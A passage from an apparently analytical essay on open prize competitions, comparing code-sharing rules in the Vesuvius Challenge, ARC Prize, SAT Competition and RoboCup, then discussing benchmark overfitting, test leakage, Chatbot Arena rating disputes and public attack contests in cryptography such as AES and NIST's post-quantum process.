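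What happened in 2023 only partly fits this. All three members of the winning team had published work for smaller prizes earlier in the year. In December, the organisers offered four more prizes of $3,000 and said they would heavily favour early releases (Vesuvius Challenge, *$12k Open Source Prizes (Dec 31)*). They still received some good submissions, but most people were "laser-focused on the Grand Prize" (Vesuvius Challenge, *Open source prizes awarded*). Several Grand Prize entries arrived in the last minutes before midnight. Some of these teams may have been hiding their results, or they may simply have finished late.

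The smaller prizes also showed entrants whom they might want to work with. Julian Schilliger, a robotics student in Zurich, had won three of them for segmentation tools. He told Freethink, in *How three students wrote history by winning the Vesuvius Challenge*, that Youssef Nader and Luke Farritor, who had focused on finding ink, wanted him on their team because the Grand Prize also required segmentation.

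The contest still runs, and its rules now differ for tools and discoveries. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Prizes*, a team can keep its code private when it submits, but must publish it under a permissive licence, such as MIT, to accept a prize. For the 2027 Grand Prize, teams must also publish their training data under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, so a company could build a product on the winning code but not on the data. The judges of the monthly progress prizes favour tools that are released early and that other people use. By contrast, anyone who finds the first letters in a scroll, or reads a whole one, must keep the discovery secret until the organisers announce the prize.

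The checking is much more thorough than in the Netflix Prize. A technical team tries to reproduce the results from the submitted code and may run the method on other scrolls. Papyrologists then independently score how legible each column is.

All this takes a lot of work. The organisers reviewed 58 submissions in July 2026 and paid 13 people or teams, according to Vesuvius Challenge's *$33.5K awarded in July*. In the October round, they gave 33 awards worth $40,750. One person received $20,000, while 26 awards were for $250 or $500, according to Vesuvius Challenge's list of prizes.

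### How a published model helped to read a scroll

The record of the 2023 contest is unusually clear about how one entrant built on another's work. In July of that year, the organisers finished a $100,000 side contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Hundreds of teams trained models to detect ink on fragments that had broken off the scrolls when people tried to open them centuries ago. The writing on these fragments is exposed, so the teams could see from photographs where the ink was.

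The ten winning teams published their code. The organisers then offered another $12,000 to people who did something useful with it. The rules in Vesuvius Challenge's *$12,000 Ink Detection Followup Prize (28 Aug)* required entries to use code from the first contest and carry an MIT or Apache licence.

At first, the models did not seem to work on the sealed scrolls. Nader, a doctoral student in Berlin, got them to work with domain adaptation, the practice of adjusting a model trained on one kind of data to handle another. In October he revealed a few columns of text and won second place in the First Letters Prize.

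Farritor won first place. He had started from a different published discovery. The organisers had hired three people to trace layers of papyrus by hand and released the flattened images. Casey Handmer, another entrant, noticed a faint "crackle" in the shape of letters in these images. He shared it with the community and won a prize. Farritor looked for more crackle, trained a model on what he found, and read the first complete word from inside a sealed scroll, the Greek for "purple".

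Nader, Farritor and Schilliger then combined their work. Their entry contained 15 columns and more than 2,000 characters, whereas the prize required 560. In less than a year, the community went from reading no letters inside a sealed scroll to reading about 5 per cent of a scroll.

We know the total gain but not how much each step contributed, because nobody repeated the final work without the Kaggle models or without the crackle. The organisers think they would have missed the deadline if any of the contributions had been absent. This is plausible, but they could not test it.

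The hired segmenters also complicate the case for open competition. The organisers considered offering prizes for segments but decided that the work was too tedious, took too long to learn and was too hard to judge. Instead, they paid salaries and published the segments, which cost more than $100 per square centimetre of papyrus and, according to the organisers, led directly to Handmer's discovery. So a small employed team, much like one a closed developer would have used, did an essential part of the work that the contest was badly suited to.

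More recently, entrants have come to depend heavily on shared models. In August 2026, Domenico Russo won $1,000 for work that included testing all 14 published ink models for a particular scan resolution. He won $5,000 in September for an ink model, reader-v2, and another $5,000 in October for an updated version, which most entrants to the First Letters prizes now use. In October and November, the organisers awarded First Letters prizes for five previously unread scrolls. They do not list which winners used Russo's model. If most of them did, his work saved them a lot of time, but any mistake the model makes about ink could appear in all their entries.

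### Publishing before the final score

A team that won the Netflix Prize could keep its method private by refusing the money. Similarly, the team MindsAI had the highest score in ARC Prize 2024, 55.5 per cent on an older version of the benchmark, but gave up the prize rather than publish its solution.

The 2026 ARC Prize rules require teams to publish their solutions before they receive their official scores on the private test, so teams cannot wait for their results before deciding whether to share. Teams must release their own code under a licence such as CC0 or MIT-0, which lets anyone use it without giving credit. Code by other people needs only an ordinary open-source licence that allows public sharing. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge also made an open-source release a condition of its prizes.

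*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions to the 2025 contest, which used visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. The best program solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles at a cost of $0.20 each. Nobody won the Grand Prize. ARC Prize lists all the winning entries as open source, including the one from MindsAI, which came third with 12.6 per cent and had kept its code private the year before.

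The winning team, NVARC, improved on a method that another team, the ARChitects, had published after the 2024 contest. NVARC's program continues to train on the examples in each puzzle before answering. The ARChitects had switched to a different method and came second with 16.5 per cent. NVARC received $25,000 and the ARChitects $10,000. Science benefits when a rival improves on published work, but a team that expects this may be less willing to publish. The organisers partly offset this by rewarding ideas as well as scores. The best paper in 2025 earned $50,000, twice the reward for the highest score, and the number of papers rose from 47 to 90.

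ARC Prize has also encouraged copying while the 2026 contest is still running. When it announced the midway winners for ARC-AGI-3, it advised newcomers to start from an official template or copy a winning entry. Two of the three winning teams had started from the same template. Both replaced its language model with Gemma-4-31B, showed the new model pictures of the game and asked it for the next move. The third-placed entry could also generate several possible moves and choose among them, but it scored best with this feature turned off.

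The winner, from Tufa Labs, was more distinctive because it let a different model write and run short programs as it played. Its developers found that their hand-built tools made the system worse, and attributed their gains to better base models and the model's ability to see images. As in the third AIMO contest, much of the progress came from models that companies had trained elsewhere. ARC Prize will announce the final results on 4 December 2026.

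These contest scores are weak evidence of how open teams compare with closed ones, because entrants have no internet access during the test and so cannot call commercial models. The Decoder had already described ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated when the 2026 contest began, but it was referring to systems that did not have to work within the contest's limits.

### Source code as the price of entry

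The SAT Competition goes further and asks everyone in its main track for code, including the losers. It compares SAT solvers, programs that take a logical formula with many true-or-false variables and must either find values that make it true or prove that none exist. Engineers use these solvers to look for errors in computer chips and software. Entrants submit their source code with a short description, and the organisers publish both under terms that at least allow research use.

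Each year's entrants can therefore start from the previous winner. Maple_LCM_Dist won the main track in 2017. The 2018 winner, MapleLCMDistChronoBT, added chronological backtracking to that solver, as its name indicates. This technique changes how far the solver retreats after reaching a contradiction. Both solvers are descended from Glucose, which was itself based on MiniSat, a solver whose short, readable code made it a popular starting point.

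The drawback is that a contest can fill up with small variations on one program, though this need not last. Kissat, which came from a separate line of solvers, won the main track in 2020. A sharing rule gives every team access to the leading design but doesn't require them to use it, so a team with a well-developed alternative can still win.

The competition also has a strong safeguard against wrong answers. When a solver finds values that make a formula true, anyone can check them by substitution. When it reports that no such values exist, the main track requires a proof that a separate program can verify, so users don't have to take the solver's answer on trust. The proof rule makes the answers more reliable, and would do so even if the solver's code were secret.

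### Sharing between seasons

The same rivals meet every year at RoboCup, a set of robot competitions best known for football. In its Standard Platform League, all teams use the same model of robot, so they can win only through better software. Teams share code or technical reports between tournaments. This is final disclosure repeated every year, because nobody can copy a new technique during the tournament in which it first appears.

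B-Human, a team from Bremen, has regularly released its code after the tournament. Other teams have built on it, but B-Human has still won the league many times. Its rivals receive last year's program while B-Human's members, who understand the code better than anyone, are working on the next one. A team that improves quickly loses less by sharing its code.

Shared code lets newcomers try an idea about passing without first spending years teaching a robot to walk. But they could also enter a former champion's program almost unchanged, so the league has required teams that use other people's code to declare it and to make contributions of their own.

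### What became of the winning systems

The solution that won the first Progress Prize in Netflix's contest blended 107 algorithms, according to a 2012 account by the company's engineers that Techdirt quoted. Netflix chose the two that performed best, matrix factorisation and restricted Boltzmann machines, which both find hidden patterns in who likes what. The engineers had to adapt them to handle the company's more than 5 billion ratings, up from 100 million in the contest, and to respond as customers added new ones. Netflix then put both into service.

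Netflix tested some of the methods from the solution that won its $1 million prize, but concluded that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then, many customers were streaming films instead of receiving discs by post, which changed what a good recommendation was. Netflix got its most useful algorithms from a $50,000 prize in the first year, and did not use the full winning system. An organiser who wants working software may do better to collect and test partial solutions early than to wait for the best score.

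Work on the winning code from the Vesuvius Challenge continued for longer. In *Vesuvius Grandprize Winning Solution*, Nader, Farritor and Schilliger direct readers to the organisers' repository, where development continues. In December 2024 the organisers paid $60,000 for a faster way to reproduce the winners' segmentation. After three years, they have replaced part of the winning system, and their current guide recommends a newer tool.

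People outside the winning team have also repaired shared code and models. One person won a prize for fixing a data leak in the training of ink models, a fault that can inflate a model's test results by including test material in its training data. Another repaired a published model that produced blank predictions. A third made a segmentation program stop on certain errors that had previously passed unnoticed. The TopCoder experiment could not show how often people who read shared code fix its faults. In the Vesuvius Challenge they do so regularly, but the organisers pay them for it every month.

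### Better scores and better systems

The Netflix Prize shows only that scores improved on customers and films already in the training data. The 2025 ARC results provide limited evidence of robustness to unfamiliar inputs, because the private puzzles were new to the programs, but the best entry failed on three quarters of them. The third-placed entrant in the 2026 midway contest also noted that results on the public games poorly predicted leaderboard results.

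The evidence from the Vesuvius Challenge is better. Models that did well on fragments failed on sealed scrolls, and entrants overcame that failure with methods they then published. Vesuvius Challenge's *Master Plan* (2025) reports that they extracted words from a second scroll in 2024. They have since found writing in several others. But the organisers do not know whether their existing ink models will work on the unread scrolls, and warn that each may need its own model. The community has become better at adapting to new scrolls, but this does not show that it has built one model that can read them all.

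The organisers also had to rule out that the models were inventing text. They pointed out that different models trained on different labels had produced very similar images of the same area. But separate programs can agree and still be wrong, as the 1986 experiment on anti-missile programs showed, and all these models used the same flattened papyrus. A more convincing safeguard was that each model looked for ink in one tiny patch at a time and had no information about Greek, so it could mistake a crack for ink but was very unlikely to produce a readable sentence by accident.

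RoboCup's Standard Platform League has made its conditions more realistic over the years, for instance by replacing its orange ball with a black-and-white one. Programs that still work after such a change are more robust than those that worked only with the old ball. Shared code helps weaker teams keep up, but the new conditions reveal whether a program is robust. None of these contests asked entrants to withstand an opponent who had studied their published code and was trying to make it fail. RoboCup comes closest, but its teams exploit each other's weaknesses only within the rules of football.

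| Device | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Annual prize for explaining the method (Netflix Prize) | Rivals learn the leader's main ideas, and the organiser can test partial solutions early | Rivals must rewrite the code, and the best methods may stay secret for most of a year |
| Frequent small prizes for open code (Vesuvius Challenge) | Useful tools spread early, specialists find teammates, and outsiders repair faults | Judging takes constant work, and front-runners may still hold back near the deadline |
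| Publication before the final score (ARC Prize) | A team cannot see its official result and then keep its code private | Teams that insist on secrecy stay out, and those that publish may lose to a rival who improves their method |
| Source code required to enter (SAT Competition) | Everyone can start from the best earlier program, and losing ideas also become public | Many entries may be variations on one design, and developers with secret code cannot take part |
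| Release between annual rounds (RoboCup) | Teams keep their advantage during the tournament, and newcomers can catch up afterwards | Improvements spread slowly, and the league needs rules about copied code |

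## Whether a high score means a robust system

A winning score can be misleading for several reasons, which need different remedies. The winner may have been lucky on the test, or the developers may have tuned the system to that particular test. The score may also be accurate but measure the wrong thing.

### Luck in choosing the winner

The earlier formula for the best of several attempts assumed that the organiser could recognise the best entry. In practice, every score contains some random error. Suppose seven teams enter a contest. The true quality of their entries follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the test adds independent random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The best of seven draws lies on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score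 is

1.35 × 1.41 ≈ 1.91

units above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the winner's lead is quality and half is luck. Its expected true quality is only about 0.96 units above the mean. If the organiser tested the winner again on new material, its score would fall by about 0.96 on average, even though nobody had cheated or tuned anything. With an error-free test, the organiser would have picked an entry about 1.35 units above the mean.

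With more entrants, the winner's score overstates its quality by more. With 42 entries, the winner's expected score is about 3.1 and its expected quality is about 1.5. The organiser still gets a better system than with seven entries.

A longer test reduces the error. If a system can solve half of all problems of a certain kind, its score has a standard error of five percentage points on a test of 100 problems and half a point on a test of 10,000. Even a large test may not distinguish the leading systems. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, compared the ten leading submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality contest on 8,400 examples that the organisers had not used for the public ranking. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first.

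### How repeated submissions leak the answers

Most contests let a team submit many times and see its score each time. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt show how high an entrant could score using only this information and no knowledge of the problem. Suppose the public ranking depends on 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. The entrant can proceed as follows.

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
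2. Keep the lists that score above 50 per cent.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of these lists give.

A random list that scores 51 per cent does slightly better than chance on the hidden answers, and a majority vote among hundreds of such lists adds up their small advantages. After 1,000 random submissions, the combined list should match about 61 per cent of the hidden answers, but it would still be right only half the time on new questions. The false gain grows roughly in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test examples.

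Entrants overfit to the test whenever they keep the changes that happen to raise their score and discard the rest. This is similar to submitting random guesses, which real entrants seldom do. Some teams overfit on purpose. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) warns that entrants might also inflate a public score to discourage rivals, or work out the hidden answers and use them as extra training data.

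The usual defence is a held-out test. Kaggle uses one much as Netflix did, and shows entrants their scores on only part of the test until the contest ends. This protects the final ranking, but not the public one that guides entrants while they work. The defence also fails if the organiser keeps reusing the hidden set. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that four ARC contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks for their running scores, and that entrants received about 10,000 scores in that time. The newer version of the benchmark has 120 tasks for running scores and another 120 for the final result.

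Blum and Hardt's Ladder method protects the public ranking itself. The organiser publishes a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the team sees its old best score again. An entrant who submits random lists therefore learns almost nothing from most of them. With a suitable margin, the error in the best published score is at most of the order of

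(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3),

however cleverly the entrant chooses each submission. A hundred times as many submissions can make the error under Kaggle's ordinary method ten times larger, but hardly change this limit. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of (log *k*/*n*)^(1/2).

A good margin is hard to choose in advance, so a second version of the Ladder sets it from the data. A new submission must beat the old one by *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between their errors on individual examples and *n* is the number of examples. On 1,785 real submissions from the photo contest, this version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle. But that contest had little overfitting to prevent, so the result shows mainly that the Ladder does no harm. The evidence that it helps comes from the mathematics and from simulated attacks.

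The Ladder also needs a large test. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* reports that the Ladder can allow severe overfitting when the test is small. With 100 examples and 1,000 submissions, the formula gives a limit of about 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring constant factors, which is too loose to offer protection.

### How much overfitting contests have produced

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The two scores generally rose together. If entrants had mostly been overfitting, private scores would have levelled off while public scores kept rising. In all but five of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, the average gap between the two scores was within two percentage points in either direction. Three of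 those five had a public or private set of about 200 examples or fewer, one drew all its test data from seven people, and in another the organisers had not divided the data at random.

The researchers found more signs of overfitting among the top tenth of submissions, but the effect was usually smaller than one percentage point. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test. Blum and Hardt had already suggested that such results occur because people who use the ranking only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one are following the Ladder's rule without knowing it.

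This is strong evidence that repeated submission causes little overfitting in ordinary contests with large test sets. Even so, a difference of one percentage point can decide who wins. *MLE-bench* (2024), which compares AI agents with Kaggle entrants, uses the private rankings because some people overfit the public ones. The private examples also usually came from the same source as the public ones, so the study couldn't show how well the programs would work on data from other sources.

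In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether image classifiers would score as well on new pictures. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are sets of labelled pictures that researchers had used to compare classifiers for about a decade. The team built a new test set for each, using the original sources and following the original procedures for choosing and labelling pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent.

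Recht and colleagues divided the fall into three parts:

fall in accuracy = overfitting to the old test + difference between the old and new pictures + sampling error.

With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, sampling error could explain about one point. To separate the other two parts, they compared older and newer models. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have gained little on the new pictures. But the results on ImageNet closely followed the line

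new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so each extra point on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. The rankings hardly changed either. The top model moved to third, the fourth moved to first, and AlexNet, a famous model from 2012, was 64th on both tests. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of the candidate pictures, the models recovered almost all of their original accuracy.

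The old leaderboard therefore showed which models were better, which is what a contest organiser needs. But none of those models was robust to unfamiliar inputs, since a small, unintended change in how people selected the pictures lowered the best one's score by more than ten points.

Contests with small tests have since produced larger falls. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for AI agents that deal with industrial equipment. One entrant told the model not to invent facts, and another had the system repeatedly review and rewrite its work. Both got high public scores, then lost 26 and 18 points respectively on hidden scenarios. According to the organisers, these measures suppressed mistakes that were common in the public scenarios, such as invented equipment names, but caused new ones elsewhere. Another entry would have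 overtaken several rivals that had beaten it by 18 points in public. Some of this is probably luck, which inflates the highest scores on a small test.

### Tests that a model has already seen

Kaggle entrants in the 2010s mostly trained their programs on data from the organiser. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, which may include the test questions and answers, so a developer can get a high score without submitting anything to a leaderboard. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrated this by deliberately training small models on public test sets. The models scored well on HELM, a well-known collection of tests, without becoming more capable in general.

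*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tried to estimate how much prior exposure to test questions affected the scores of four recent models. It gave each model no credit for questions the model appeared to have seen.

| Model | Original average | Without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
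| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE, the model with the highest score, dropped to last place under a method that assumes a model would otherwise have failed every question it had seen. That assumption is too harsh, because ERNIE would probably have solved some of those questions anyway. The drop shows that ERNIE's lead is unreliable, but not that it is the weakest of the four models.

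Leaks are also hard to detect from outside. One common check is to reword the questions and see whether the score falls. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a model whose score on ARC, a multiple-choice test unrelated to ARC-AGI, rose by 49 points after it was trained on the test's questions. A rewording check missed the leak entirely because it left the answer options unchanged.

The organisers of a 2025 contest on understanding films avoided the problem by building the final test from films released during the contest. *SF20K Competition 2025* (2026) reports that the team that led the main public ranking did not finish in the top three.

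### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type whatever prompts they like, so it has no fixed questions to leak. They read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that it beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

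*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few large companies could still inflate their ratings. A company could test many versions privately and publish only the best rating, which would benefit from the same luck as the winner among the seven entries. The paper draws on about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also uses 5,800 comparisons collected from the site, in which it identifies 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google.

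To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues' paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of quality. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It added that the ratings of the two identical models were within each other's margins of error.

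That last point is correct, but a company that can choose the higher of two ratings benefits from this error. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If they are ordinary 95 per cent margins, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would be overrated by about 22. LMArena's figure of 11 is plausible if each version gets enough votes to halve the standard error. As LMArena points out, private testing also helps a company find its best version.

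Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. LMArena did not adopt this. Under its September 2025 rules, every provider can test several versions privately, but LMArena marks a newly released model's rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These votes test the best-scoring version again, which corrects for luck in its earlier score.

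New votes offer less protection against training on the Arena's own data. Companies can collect the questions that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30 per cent. Many questions recur from month to month. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5 to 65.9.

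LMArena objected that a language model scores the answers in ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show how people would have voted. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6 per cent with the Arena's, but such a correlation may weaken once developers train for the test. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the site, and LMArena is defending its own product.

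### An accurate score on the wrong test

If an organiser collects new test examples of the same kind as before, a score that came from overfitting will fall. But if the test measures the wrong thing, the score will stay high and the system will still disappoint its users.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers visitors prefer, not which are correct. The site's founders, LMSYS (2024), found that votes correlate with subjective qualities such as being conversational. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model rose to second place, although users did not find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* suggests that the reason may have been that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". Voters may have truly preferred that version, and more votes would not have corrected the ranking for someone who wanted accurate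 answers. Ratings by users of AI companions have the same problem.

The first version of ARC-AGI, which was meant to test abstract reasoning, had a similar weakness. The best single entry in 2020 solved only 20 per cent of the hidden tasks, but *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the year's entries together solved 49 per cent, all by some form of brute-force search. Keeping the tasks secret could not fix this weakness, because search could solve many of them without abstract reasoning.

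A test can also leave out the conditions that matter most. Programs that assess building damage from satellite images are often designed for one type of sensor, or for pairs of pictures from before and after a disaster. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that in a real earthquake, nobody can guarantee which sensor will be available or whether an earlier picture exists. A program could win a carefully run contest on paired pictures and still be useless to rescuers who have only a picture taken after the earthquake.

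### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test, used once | Tuning to the public scores | Luck in choosing the winner, and a badly chosen task |
| Fresh data, collected after entries are final | Leaked questions and, if the organiser retests the winner, luck | Conditions missing from the new data |
| Worst-case scoring | A good average that hides failures in some conditions | Conditions that nobody thought to include |
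| Penalties for false claims | Guessing and false alarms | Errors that the judges cannot recognise |

Hidden tests work better when the organiser plans for a leak. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of 1,670 questions on Thai law, has a hidden part for ranking models, a public part for practice and a reserve of 672 questions to replace the hidden ones if they leak. A model that scores far higher on the public part than on the hidden part has probably trained on the public questions.

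Worst-case scoring ranks entries by their result in the condition they handle worst. Suppose program A is right every time in nine regions and half the time in a tenth, while program B is right 90 per cent of the time in all ten. A has the higher average, 95 per cent to 90, but worst-case scoring ranks B first because A scores only 50 per cent in its worst region. Rescuers who don't know where the next earthquake will strike may well prefer B.

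Luck also affects the lowest of several scores, but it tends to make that score too low. With 100 test pictures per region, B's lowest regional score would average about 85 per cent even though its true accuracy is 90 per cent in every region. Worst-case scoring therefore needs a large test for each condition. It also covers only the conditions the organiser lists, and an attacker can look for others. A claim of robustness to attack needs a contest in which people design attacks on the entries.

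Penalties for false claims matter most for systems that run unattended, because nobody is there to discard the wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points and no answer earns zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). A system should therefore always guess if there is no penalty, but a penalty of three points means it should answer only when it is at least 75 per cent sure. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge applied a multiplier to teams' scores based on the accuracy of their submissions, according to *SoK* (2026).

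Judges can penalise only the errors they recognise. In the SAT Competition, a computer can verify a solver's proof, but a software repair can pass every automatic check and still be wrong.

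## Contests in which designs are attacked

Cryptographers have the longest experience with contests in which people try to break the entries. They publish a design, invite anyone to attack it, and begin to trust it after years of failed attacks.

### Why cryptographers publish their designs

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. The best known, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is a short secret, such as a string of 128 random bits. An army can quickly replace a lost key, but if its security depends on a secret design, one captured machine can force it to redesign the whole system.

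The principle requires only that a cipher remain secure if its design is published, so an organisation can accept it and still keep the design secret as an additional obstacle to attackers. Publishing the design is useful because outsiders may notice flaws that the designers missed, preferably before anyone relies on the cipher.

Some widely used secret ciphers turned out to be very weak. MIFARE Classic, a contactless card introduced in 1994, had a secret cipher with a 48-bit key. London used the card for public transport, and many companies used it for building passes. In December 2007, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had worked out much of the cipher by photographing the layers of the chip under a microscope. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands reconstructed the rest in 2008 and found a way to recover keys within a second on ordinary hardware. The manufacturer,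 NXP, asked a Dutch court to stop the researchers from publishing, but the court refused.

The ciphers in TETRA, a radio standard used by police and emergency services, were secret for more than 25 years. In 2023 the Dutch security company Midnight Blue reported that it had extracted them from a radio. One of them, TEA1, reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits, leaving about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a home computer can try in minutes. The researchers called this a backdoor. ETSI, the European standards body responsible for TETRA, disagreed and said that export controls had determined the strength of the encryption. It later published the algorithms.

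These examples are a biased sample, because the public rarely hears about secret ciphers that nobody has broken. Midnight Blue did not find a similar shortcut in TEA2, which European emergency services use. Secrecy doesn't make a cipher weak, but it can keep a weak one in service for decades, because independent researchers cannot easily examine it and attackers have no reason to report the flaws they find.

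### How NIST eliminates ciphers

NIST began its contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 1997 to replace an older cipher whose 56-bit key had become too short. Entrants had to publish a full specification of their cipher and their own analysis of its strength, and to let everyone use it without royalties if it won. Fifteen designs entered the first round in 1998. Cryptographers then attacked them, and many were entrants with a strong interest in finding faults in rival designs. They broke MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it.

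NIST narrowed the candidates to five in 1999. Nobody had a practical attack on any of the finalists, so NIST also had to compare their speed, safety margins and suitability for small devices. In 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it published the standard the following year. The best published attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, roughly a quarter of the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every key, which is still far too many to be practical.

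A second contest dealt with public-key cryptography, which lets computers agree on keys and sign messages without first sharing a secret. A large quantum computer could break the methods in common use, so NIST asked for replacements.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | NIST calls for designs |
| December 2017 | 69 candidates enter the first round |
| January 2019 | 26 remain |
| July 2020 | 7 finalists and 8 alternates remain |
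| July 2022 | NIST selects 4 and keeps 4 others for further study |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the first three standards |
| March 2025 | NIST selects a fifth design, HQC |

Designers could make small changes between rounds, so an attack did not always eliminate an entry. If the attack only reduced the safety margin, they could choose larger keys.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Two prominent candidates failed in 2022. One was Rainbow, a digital signature method first published in 2005, whose security depended on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. It was one of three signature methods among the finalists. In February, Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM Research in Zurich, showed how to recover a secret key from its matching public key. For the lowest security level in Rainbow's second-round version, this took an average of 53 hours on a laptop. NIST did not select Rainbow.

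SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, was based on a 2011 proposal and was attractive because its keys were very small. NIST kept it for further study in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core.

SIKE relied on the difficulty of finding a hidden route between two elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects common in cryptography. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE without solving that problem in general. They combined a theorem from 1997 with extra information that SIKE had to publish so that both sides could complete the calculation. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure.

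Both attacks came before NIST had made either design a standard, and contests of this kind are meant to find flaws by that stage. The attackers needed only public documents and cheap computers. An organisation developing SIKE in private would have found the flaw only if it employed somebody who knew the relevant area of geometry and thought of applying it. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real internet connections in 2019, but they combined it with an established method, so breaking SIKE would not have been enough to read the traffic.

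The same cases show that public scrutiny can be slow. When they were broken, Rainbow had been public for about 17 years and the idea behind SIKE for 11, and both had spent more than four years in the contest. If Beullens had found his attack a few years later, Rainbow might already have been a standard.

Bayes' rule can show how much confidence to place in a design that has survived attack. Suppose, for illustration, that half of new designs have a fatal flaw, and that researchers take five years on average to find one, with the same chance of finding it at any time. The probability that a design is flawed then falls to 27 per cent if no one has found a flaw after five years, 12 per cent after ten and 3 per cent after 17. If few people understand the mathematics, flaws take longer to find on average, so surviving for a given time is weaker evidence that a design is sound. The number of years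 a design has been public is therefore a crude measure of how closely people have examined it.

NIST also reduced the risk that a single discovery would break every design it chose. Three of its first four selections use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The fourth uses hash functions, and HQC uses error-correcting codes. An advance against lattices could still do great damage, but it would probably not break the other two designs.

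### Every attack against every defence

Machine learning researchers borrowed part of this method in 2017. They were studying adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The changes to a photograph can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it against attacks they had chosen themselves, so a good result could mean only that the attacks were weak.

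Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe a contest that Google Brain ran for NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference. In the first track, entrants wrote programs that altered images so that an unknown classifier would give any wrong label. In the second, the programs had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label. In the third, entrants built classifiers to resist these attacks.

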